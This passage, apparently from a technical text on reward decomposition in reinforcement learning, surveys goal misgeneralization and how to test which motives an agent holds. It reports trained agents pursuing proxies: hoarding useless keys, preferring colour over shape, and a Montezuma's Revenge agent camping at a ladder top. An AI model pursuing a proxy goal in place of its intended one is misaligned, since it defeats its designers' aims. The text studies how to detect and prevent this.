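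U(s,a) = Σ w_i R_i(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, U consists of 400 numbers that can take any values. With three heads, the right-hand side has only 3 weights and 100 potentials to adjust, so the heads cannot express most possible motives. This count proves that gaps exist, but it is little help in estimating how often they matter, because many of the missing motives would be arbitrary patterns that no agent is likely to learn.

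Reversible mixtures of the components, such as the half-turn, leave the set of motives the heads can express unchanged, because any weighted sum of the new components is also a weighted sum of the old ones, and vice versa. Merging parcels and safety into one component makes the set smaller. Shaping can't help with the canal, since it changes the return of both routes by the same amount.

### Keys that open nothing

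Langosco and colleagues produced a clear case of such a motive in a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up keys and uses one up to open each chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

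The agent loses reward by taking the detours because later rewards count for less. Suppose it already holds a key, the last chest is two steps to its right and a useless key is two steps to its left. Picking up a key takes one step, and opening the last chest ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and a chest worth 10, the routes compare as follows.

| Route | Steps to the chest | Chest return |
|---|---|---|
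| Straight to the chest | 2 | 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 |
| Key first | 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78 |

An accurate chest head rates the direct route 3.32 higher than the route the policy takes. No weight on this head would make the policy's route the single best choice. With a positive weight the direct route is better, with a weight of zero the two are equal, and with a negative weight the agent would do best never to open the chest.

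This comparison is between whole routes, whereas component Q-values compare single steps and can give the opposite impression. If the agent took one step towards the chest and then turned back for the key, it would open the chest on step 9, for a return of 3.87. A first step towards the key is worth 4.78. An accurate chest head therefore assigns a higher value to the step towards the key, and an engineer who looked only at that choice might conclude that the agent was turning left for the sake of the chest. The detour would be clear from the head's values one step from the chest, where opening it is worth 9 and turning back is worth 4.30.

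### Colour, shape or something else

Even when a motive is clearly missing, it can be hard to identify. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem). The agent seemed to pursue colour rather than shape. Its reward had no separate components for colour and shape, which always occurred together in training.

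Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this result with more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They noticed that shrinking the image for the original agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference, their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

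When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, however, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial network weights and their training mazes. The researchers traced much of the difference to the network receiving each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. They concluded that agents using the red channel chose the gem, while those using the green channel chose the green line.

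This explanation is incomplete. An agent's choice between a green line and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it also cared about shape. An engineer who added a head for "yellow things" in response to the original result would have misdescribed many of these agents.

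Missing motives can also come from earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in a maze, some with one shape as the goal and others with one and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Training had given the agents no reason to have consistent preferences between these objects, but a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. In these mazes shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the earlier result. Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them.

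Brown and Young model this by scoring each feature and adding up the scores of an object's features. Training raises the scores of the current goal's features until they add up to a fixed total. Suppose that total is 4, all scores start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trains on blue diamonds, then on red diamonds.

| After training on | Blue | Red | Diamond | Blue diamond's total | Red diamond's total |
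|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamonds | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Then red diamonds | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In the second stage, a red diamond starts with a total score of 2, so the red and diamond scores each need to rise by only 1. The blue score stays at 2 because nothing in this stage changes it. The model predicts that the agent prefers a blue diamond to a red one, even though only red diamonds now earn a reward. A value head trained on the current reward would have no term for blue.

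### Why training hides proxies

As in CoinRun, training rewards can't distinguish a proxy from the intended goal when both require the same behaviour. For instance, with 2 keys and 4 chests, an agent that wants keys and one that wants only chests must each pick up both keys.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that occur more often. Keys occur more often, because the agent reaches a key before it can open a chest. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

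*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses when ordinary training can miss such a proxy. In some levels of a game, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In others, which the paper calls distinguishing, pursuing the proxy can reduce the true return by more than some amount C, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. In practice, training stops at a policy within some margin ε of the best. By the paper's first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that is best for the proxy after deployment and falls short on the true goal by more than βC.

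A policy that earns nothing in the distinguishing levels still loses at most α on average. Suppose the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes, and a mouse always goes to that corner. Ignoring discounting, its average return is at least 0.99. A training procedure that accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best will accept this mouse, even if it never finds cheese placed elsewhere.

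The proposed alternative uses regret, the gap between a policy's return on a level and the best possible return there. Minimax regret training tries to minimize the largest regret across levels. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in some mazes, so its largest regret is at least 1 however rare those mazes are. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best true return under any mix of the available levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy within ε of the minimax optimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.

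The practical methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. A more advanced version also makes small edits to the stored levels. The researchers compared these methods with ordinary training in three grid worlds.

| Grid world | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at less |
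| Cheese usually on a dish | About 1% | Worked at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret, but one version with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training |

The failure in Keys and Chests came from the regret estimates. The practical methods use the highest return the agent has achieved on a level as their estimate of the best possible return. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the methods underestimated the agent's regret. With the exact best return, the advanced version worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

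These results are good evidence that regret-based training makes an agent less likely to pursue proxies that reduce its reward. The theorem assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels and that the situations the agent later faces were available in training. It also concerns only return, so a policy could still pursue a proxy that never reduces its reward.

Improving the reward alone does less. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, had a language model compare an agent's runs in mazes with cheese in random places, then used the model's preferences as the reward for further training in the original mazes. The agent generalised better for seven of the ten reported sizes of the region near the corner where cheese could appear. It did not improve when the cheese was always in the same place. A better reward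 cannot correct the agent if the cheese-seeking and corner-seeking policies make identical moves.

### Goals that no state-based reward can state

The missing motives described so far could all be reward components, since a program can easily record when an agent picks up a key or reaches a yellow object. Other goals can't, because the components in this kind of agent are normally Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

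Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks. In one example, the agent must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. Another example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state.

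A robot patrols two streets in turn, forever. To wear its tyres evenly, it should drive on the left in one street and on the right in the other, and it doesn't matter which is which. Let f(L) and f(R) be the total discounted rewards for always driving on the left or right in the first street, and g(L) and g(R) the same for the second. The two good policies have returns f(L) + g(R) and f(R) + g(L). The two bad ones have returns f(L) + g(L) and f(R) + g(R). Both pairs add up to the same total, so the good policies can't both have higher returns than the bad ones.

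If no Markov reward can express a motive, adding heads doesn't help as long as the agent sums them, because a sum of Markov rewards is another Markov reward. The agent needs either a richer state or a different way to combine its heads. If the heads are only missing a component, one extra signal could supply it.

If the state also recorded which side the robot used in the previous street, a component could penalize using the same side again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) discusses reward machines, which add just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one.

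*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) takes the other approach and sets a minimum for each component's return. For each street where the patrolling robot drives on the right, one component gives 1 and the other gives −1. The minimum returns are 2 and −8, respectively. With γ = 0.9, the four policies compare as follows.

| Drives on the right in | First return | Second return | Meets both minimums? |
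|---|---|---|---|
| Neither street | 0 | 0 | No |
| First street only | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Second street only | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Both streets | 10 | −10 | No |

With equal weights, the two components always add to zero, so their sum would give the robot no reason to prefer one policy over another. But the same two heads can represent the goal if the robot checks each one separately.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a rule for combining several rewards can be written as a single Markov reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priorities, maximizing whichever component has the lowest return, or maximizing one component subject to a minimum for another. The earlier robot used the last kind of rule when it rejected any route with a safety value below 2.

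Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 5.5, so a value head gives it the higher value. A cautious agent might instead maximize the average square root of its return, which is 2.24 for the safe policy and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a curved function of the return across all possible histories. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which the state doesn't normally record.

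*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds that information to the state as a number called stock. After each reward r, the stock changes from c to (c + r)/γ. Suppose an agent should earn a return of exactly 10, so its stock starts at −10. With γ = 0.9, a first reward of 1 changes the stock to (−10 + 1)/0.9 = −10. The agent needs 9 more, but its later rewards are discounted by 0.9, so their return measured from the next step must be 10. The agent also learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various scores that the researchers specified through the stock.

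A third kind of goal concerns what an agent could do. A reward can express an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" in any one known environment, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses it in all environments.

All these results concern how a goal ranks different policies. Watching a single policy that makes fixed choices can't prove that no Markov reward can express its goal, because a contrived reward for exactly those choices would also fit the behavior.

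### Adding a head for the suspected motive

An engineer who suspects that the agent in Keys and Chests pursues keys can record each key the agent collects and train a new head on that signal, even if it isn't part of the reward. In the earlier example, the agent picks up the useless key on step 3, so the new head would predict 0.9³ = 0.73 for the key-first route and 0 for the direct one. If each key were worth more than about 4.55, the key-first route would have the higher total. With the new head added, the heads can therefore express a motive that fits the detour.

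But the new head's accuracy doesn't show that the agent has this motive. In a training maze where every key is useful, an agent that wants only chests may take the same path as one that wants keys, and a key head would learn the same predictions for both. The engineer could also train accurate heads for left turns or time spent near walls, but their accuracy wouldn't be evidence that the agent pursues either. A head can learn to predict anything that follows reliably from the agent's behaviour, provided its input contains enough information.

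We also can't read a head's weight from the head itself. The figure of 4.55 is the weight that would make the detour worthwhile, on the assumption that the agent weighs keys against chests. If the engineer gave keys a positive weight in the reward and retrained the agent, the new agent might well seek keys, but this would tell us little about the old one.

In mazes with surplus keys, one agent collects the extra keys and the other doesn't, so accurate key heads for the two agents would differ. An engineer could see the same difference by counting the keys each agent collects.

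### What the listed components leave unexplained

Choices that the listed components can't account for are better evidence of a missing motive. Suppose researchers put an agent in the same position between a key and a chest 100 times, and it goes for the useless key in 90 of them. A common model of imperfect choice gives the probability of the detour as

1/(1 + e^(−βD))

where D is the value of the detour minus the value of the direct route, and β is zero or more and measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. With chests as the only component, D is −3.32, so the model can't give the detour a probability above 50%. If each key is also worth k, D becomes 0.73k − 3.32. With β = 1, a k of about 7.6 gives the observed 90%.

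*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a related idea into a general score. For each level of competence at a given goal, it takes the most random policy that performs at that level. The score measures how well the best-fitting of these policies predicts the agent's actions. An engineer could use the score to compare the rewarded goal with one that also includes keys.

A better fit still doesn't prove a motive. The agent may be pursuing chests and collect extra keys by mistake because it can't tell that it has enough. It may also pick up keys out of habit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish goals from habits by the way goals combine with new knowledge to change behaviour. An agent with a goal should change its route when it learns that the old one no longer works, whereas an agent acting out of habit may keep taking the old route.

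Langosco and colleagues tested a way to separate goals from fixed routines in a small grid world. They calculated how probable an agent's path was if the agent was heading for some square, and how probable it was if the agent was following some unoptimized rule. One policy reliably went to where its target had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another policy had memorized a route and behaved randomly when it started elsewhere. The probability that it was pursuing a goal was 0.067.

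The calculation worked because the researchers could list every candidate goal, one for each square the agent could reach. In Keys and Chests, someone would first have to think of keys as a candidate goal, and in the maze with the yellow line, they would have to think of colour channels.

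## Which tests could show that a component is a terminal motive?

An engineer who has thought of the right candidate motive and recorded it as a component still has to show that the agent pursues it for its own sake. A value head can't settle this alone, because it predicts all the reward that a state leads to. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a chess player who protects the queen only because it helps them win. The right reward for this player is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. An accurate value head would still usually rate a position with the queen far above the same position without it.

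Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the current state's value gives the current state's own reward. This only recovers the reward code, which the designer already had, and doesn't show whether the delivery robot wants deliveries for their own sake.

### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) works out exactly what can happen when someone mistakes value for reward. The paper considers an AI system that misreads a person's goals, but a person who reads an agent's high values as its goals makes the same mistake.

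The model has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability, ε. The next state is the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and the agent can either stay or move on. The last is the terminal goal, which gives a large reward, M, and sends the agent back to the common state. Judged by average reward per step, the best policy always moves on, while the worst goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, averaging −1.

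A proxy reward conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward, V is each state's value under the best policy (with rewards measured relative to the average), and β is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. If M is 100, ε is 0.01, β is 0.03 and we set the common state's value to zero, we get these figures.

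| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. Repeating the round earns 99/102 = 0.97 per step in true reward and about 1.0 in proxy reward. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step in true reward but 1.9 in proxy reward, so an agent trained on the proxy stays there. Marklund and colleagues prove that any minimum degree of conflation, however small, leads to this worst outcome once M is large enough and ε small enough. This happens because the environment prevents the agent from visiting the rewarding state often and lets it easily remain in a state with high value but poor reward.

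Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback stayed at the top of the ladder. People who compare clips of play tend to favour clips that end in a promising position, but the usual learning method assumes that they judge only the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by where they lead, this method learns the value function instead of the reward. Van Roy describes a model of people's choices that adds the value of a clip's last state to the reward within the clip, so that the system can learn value and reward separately.

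A value head could assign a high value to the top of a ladder whether the agent wants to be there or wants a key further on. To distinguish these motives, researchers can look at what the agent does when it reaches the top. An agent that wants the key will keep going, while one that wants to be at the top will stay.

### What behaviour alone can establish

Watching what an agent does also has limits. Skalse and colleagues treat any source of data as a function that takes a reward and returns what an observer would see. Rewards that produce the same data form a class, and even unlimited data from that source can't distinguish between them. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the class gives the same answer to the observer's question.

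| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that the observer can't detect |
|---|---|
| How often the agent takes each action, if a known formula makes better actions more likely | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average |
| Every best action in each state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| The agent's preferences between gambles over whole runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, multiplying by a positive number, and changes to steps the agent can never reach |

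Reward shaping alone can turn a means into an end. Suppose the robot gets 0 for pressing the lift button, which takes it to the customer's door, and 10 for handing over the parcel there. Shaping then assigns the door a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the button now earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and handing over the parcel earns 10 − 10 = 0. The robot rides the lift in order to deliver the parcel under the first reward, but only for the ride itself under the second. In this building, the same behaviour is optimal under both rewards.

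Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much freedom remains. Their agent gets a bonus of strength λ for varying its actions, as in soft actor-critic. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward makes π the best policy and v its value function:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

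With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 are the values of v, one for each state, which can be chosen freely.

A value head supplies the v that the formula needs, but the designer trained it on the designer's own reward, so the result doesn't identify the agent's goal. If the policy is optimal for that reward, the formula gives the same reward back, and all the shaped versions of it remain equally good explanations. If the policy isn't optimal for that reward, the formula gives a different reward for which the policy would be optimal. That would reveal a mismatch, but another v would give another reward, and the policy would fit both equally well.

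Any such inference also requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate treat errors in this assumption as a separate problem from ambiguity. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future exponentially, although behavioural research suggests that they don't. An observer who assumes that the robot chooses almost perfectly could take a repeated mistake for a preference.

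### Watching the agent in several environments

When a robot presses the lift button in a building with a working lift, we can infer only that the reward for pressing plus the discounted value of what follows is high. Disconnecting the lift removes the value of what follows. A robot that knows the lift is disconnected and wants to make deliveries will stop pressing the button, while one that gets a reward of 9 for the press itself will continue.

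Changing how much the agent discounts the future can also separate the two. Suppose the robot could do another job worth 7 instead. With γ = 0.9, a delivery one step after the button press is worth 9, so both robots press. With γ = 0.5, the delivery is worth only 5, so the robot that wants deliveries takes the other job.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine its reward up to an added constant. Each environment allows a whole family of rewards, one for each v, but the true reward must belong to both families. Two functions v₁ and v₂ can hide a change in the reward from both sets of observations only if, for every state and action,

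v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

where the subscripts refer to the two environments. If only constant functions satisfy all these equations, the ambiguity is gone except for the constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this into a condition on the rank of a matrix, roughly the number of independent equations, which is easy to check and both necessary and sufficient.

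*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to identify an agent's reward, apart from its scale and any added constant. Those can't be determined because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change behaviour in any environment. Experiments also can't rule out that the agent has no preferences at all, since such an agent could behave in any way, including exactly like a keen courier.

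These results depend on what the reward can depend on. Amin and Singh's rewards depend only on the state, and those of Cao and colleagues depend on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can also depend on the next state, a reward inferred in one environment may be completely wrong in any other environment where actions have different effects. The experimenter must also assume that the agent pursues the same reward competently in every environment. A planner might do this, but a network with fixed weights may perform poorly in an unfamiliar one.

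### Changing a weight, or taking the reward away

The quickest intervention is to change a component's weight while the agent is acting. This works only if the agent uses its value heads to choose actions, and it shows which components currently support a choice.

Suppose the robot's battery is low and it must choose between a road with a charger and one without. The parcel head gives the road with the charger 12 and the other road 4, because a flat battery would end the day's deliveries. The battery head gives them 20 and 5. If we remove the battery head, the robot still takes the road with the charger, because charging lets it make more deliveries. If we remove the parcel head instead, it takes the same road for the battery reward. Like the father who wants his child to do well, the robot has two reasons for the same choice, and removing either one leaves its behaviour unchanged.

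MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the heads describe only the policy the agent has learned, so changing the weights doesn't show what to expect after retraining.

A slower test is to stop giving the agent a reward and let it keep learning. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes imagines a human version in which an alien removes a person's desire for the respect of people they admire. The next time the person tells a joke that others enjoy, they feel nothing, and after a few repeats they stop telling jokes. Other habits take longer to fade. Someone who had become a football fan only because it helped them fit in might keep watching for months before being a fan stopped feeling worthwhile.

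The same delay occurs in an agent that learns from one step at a time. Suppose the parcel head predicts 8.1, 9 and 10 at the last three steps of a delivery, and the designer then stops rewarding deliveries. If each prediction moves all the way to its target, the predictions are 8.1, 9 and 0 after one run, 8.1, 0 and 0 after the second, and all zero after the third.

A commenter on the post replied that this describes model-free learning, in which the agent learns values without predicting what its actions will lead to. A model-based learner looks ahead, sees that approval is now worth nothing, and changes its behaviour immediately. Psychologists change the reward at the end of a maze to find out which kind of learning a mouse is using. Byrnes answered that both terms cover many different algorithms.

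The reply is still a good reason not to infer motives from how quickly a behaviour fades, because a slow fade is evidence about how the agent updates its values. The order in which behaviours fade can show which ones depended on the reward, and a behaviour that never fades must have some other support. But training changes the agent during the test, so the robot may have wanted deliveries for their own sake at the start and lost that motive along with the reward.

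Removing the reward with training switched off tests whether an agent wanted the reward itself or wanted parcels to arrive. An agent that knows the reward is gone should stop delivering in the first case and continue in the second. An ordinary actor trained by PPO never receives the reward as an input, so removing it doesn't change the actor's behavior.

### Retraining without a component

Retraining an agent without one reward component shows what that component contributes to training. It is the direct way to measure the component's ideal influence, which MacGlashan and colleagues only approximate. If robots trained without the battery reward still keep themselves charged, then rewarding deliveries alone can teach them to do so. The original robots may still want to be charged for its own sake, since their training rewarded it. If the new robots let their batteries run flat, then the battery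 reward was needed to produce the habit of charging, but this doesn't show why the original robots charge.

The Bipedal Walker experiment is a milder test of the same kind. The researchers raised the weight on the falling penalty from 0.01 to nearly 1 during training. With the full penalty from the start, the forward head's early predictions stayed close to zero, and in many runs the agent didn't move. Agents that started with a low weight made faster early progress, which is good evidence that the full penalty had been slowing the others down.

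Comparing the two groups gives much weaker evidence about what a trained walker wants. The penalty's weight was close to its full value after a million training steps, so after that both groups were learning from almost the same reward function. MacGlashan and colleagues also note that their method eventually finds good policies without the adjustment. A fall also ends the run, so a walker that could earn another 50 by going forward loses that 50 if it falls. It would therefore have a reason to stay upright even if the penalty's weight were zero. Training some walkers with the weight at zero throughout would show whether they can learn to balance for that reason alone, but not whether walkers trained with the penalty avoid falling for its own sake.

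### Separating a component from its companions

In a separation test, the experimenter separates things that always occurred together in training. Researchers did this by moving the coin in CoinRun and by supplying surplus keys in Keys and Chests. Suppose all the robot's customers lived on one street during training and then moved. If the robot follows them, it isn't just driving a familiar route. If it keeps visiting the old street, accurate parcel predictions from before the move were no evidence that it wanted to deliver.

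The test can only separate candidate motives that the experimenter has thought of. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that its score can be misleadingly low if an agent pursues something nobody measured, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they spend time in different places. It suggests, but doesn't test, that true goals may keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, while features that merely accompanied them stop.

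Separating one possible motive from another also doesn't show that either is terminal. A robot that follows its customers to a new street may want to deliver their parcels as an end in itself, or it may want something that deliveries bring.

### Cutting off the consequences

Suppose the robot can charge its battery only when customers let it do so after a delivery. It might want the deliveries themselves or only the electricity. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that when an agent's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its measured goal-directedness towards the intermediate outcome is at least as high as towards the final one. The paper calls such intermediate outcomes pseudo-terminal goals. Its score therefore can't show that the robot makes deliveries only as a means to get electricity.

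In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that breaks the connection. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the ice made the mouse slide the wrong way 75% of the time, these probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would go left.

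The mouse's choices therefore depend on how the ice affects its position. To find out whether the mouse cares about position for its own sake, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse no longer adapts to changes in the ice, position mattered only because of the cheese. In general, an agent values something for its own sake if it still adapts to changes in how that thing comes about when the thing no longer has any effects.

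The table applies these ideas to a robot that plans with its value heads but can also act from habit. In the second test, deliveries no longer bring a charge, and the robot can charge freely at the depot. It knows about each change.

| Hypothesis | Customers move to another street | Deliveries stop bringing a charge | Designer leaves out the parcel head |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants parcels delivered | Goes to the new street | Keeps delivering | Stops delivering |
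| It wants the charge that deliveries bring | Goes to the new street | Stops delivering | Keeps delivering, because the battery head still favours it |
| It follows a route habit | Drives the old route | Drives the old route | Drives the old route |

The first test identifies the habit, and the second distinguishes the other two hypotheses. Kenton and colleagues' definition combines the two tests. The experimenter first stops deliveries from bringing a charge, and then moves the customers. A robot that still goes to the new street is pursuing deliveries for some reason other than the charge. Deliveries could be a terminal motive even if the robot also wants the charge, since a terminal motive only has to be pursued partly for its own sake. But the robot might be pursuing deliveries for another effect, such as a door opening. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to cut off every effect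 that could matter.

The test also requires an agent that can respond to what it learns. Kenton and colleagues note that a trained policy with fixed weights usually won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, although training with those effects would have produced a different policy. Their definition counts the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. An experimenter could retrain the robot after each change, but training optimises for whatever the designer rewards. The test would then show that the designer's reward is terminal for the training process, and would reveal little about the robot. The test is more informative for a planner, or for any agent that can change its behaviour without retraining when it learns about a change.

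### Results that survive a new division

Some of these results depend on how the designer divided the reward. But if the robot learned only from the total, it responds the same way to customers moving, or to deliveries no longer bringing a charge, however the designer divided that total.

Removing a head or retraining without a component is different, because the division determines what the experimenter removes. Ignoring the battery, the earlier mixture has one component made up of seven-eighths of the parcel reward plus all the safety reward, and another made up of the remaining eighth of the parcel reward. A robot retrained without the first component still earns something for each delivery but has no reason to look out for pedestrians. A robot retrained without the second delivers carefully. Both robots still deliver, so an experimenter might conclude that neither component is needed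 for deliveries. Under the original division, removing the parcel component removes all the reward for delivering.

The experimenter can avoid this problem by naming an event instead of a component. The instruction "stop rewarding deliveries" specifies the same new total reward however the designer divided the old one into components, so it works for both retraining and reward removal. The conclusion should also name the event, as in "the robot delivers parcels for their own sake", because that could be true under every division, whereas "the first component is a terminal motive" could become false when the designer changes the list of components.
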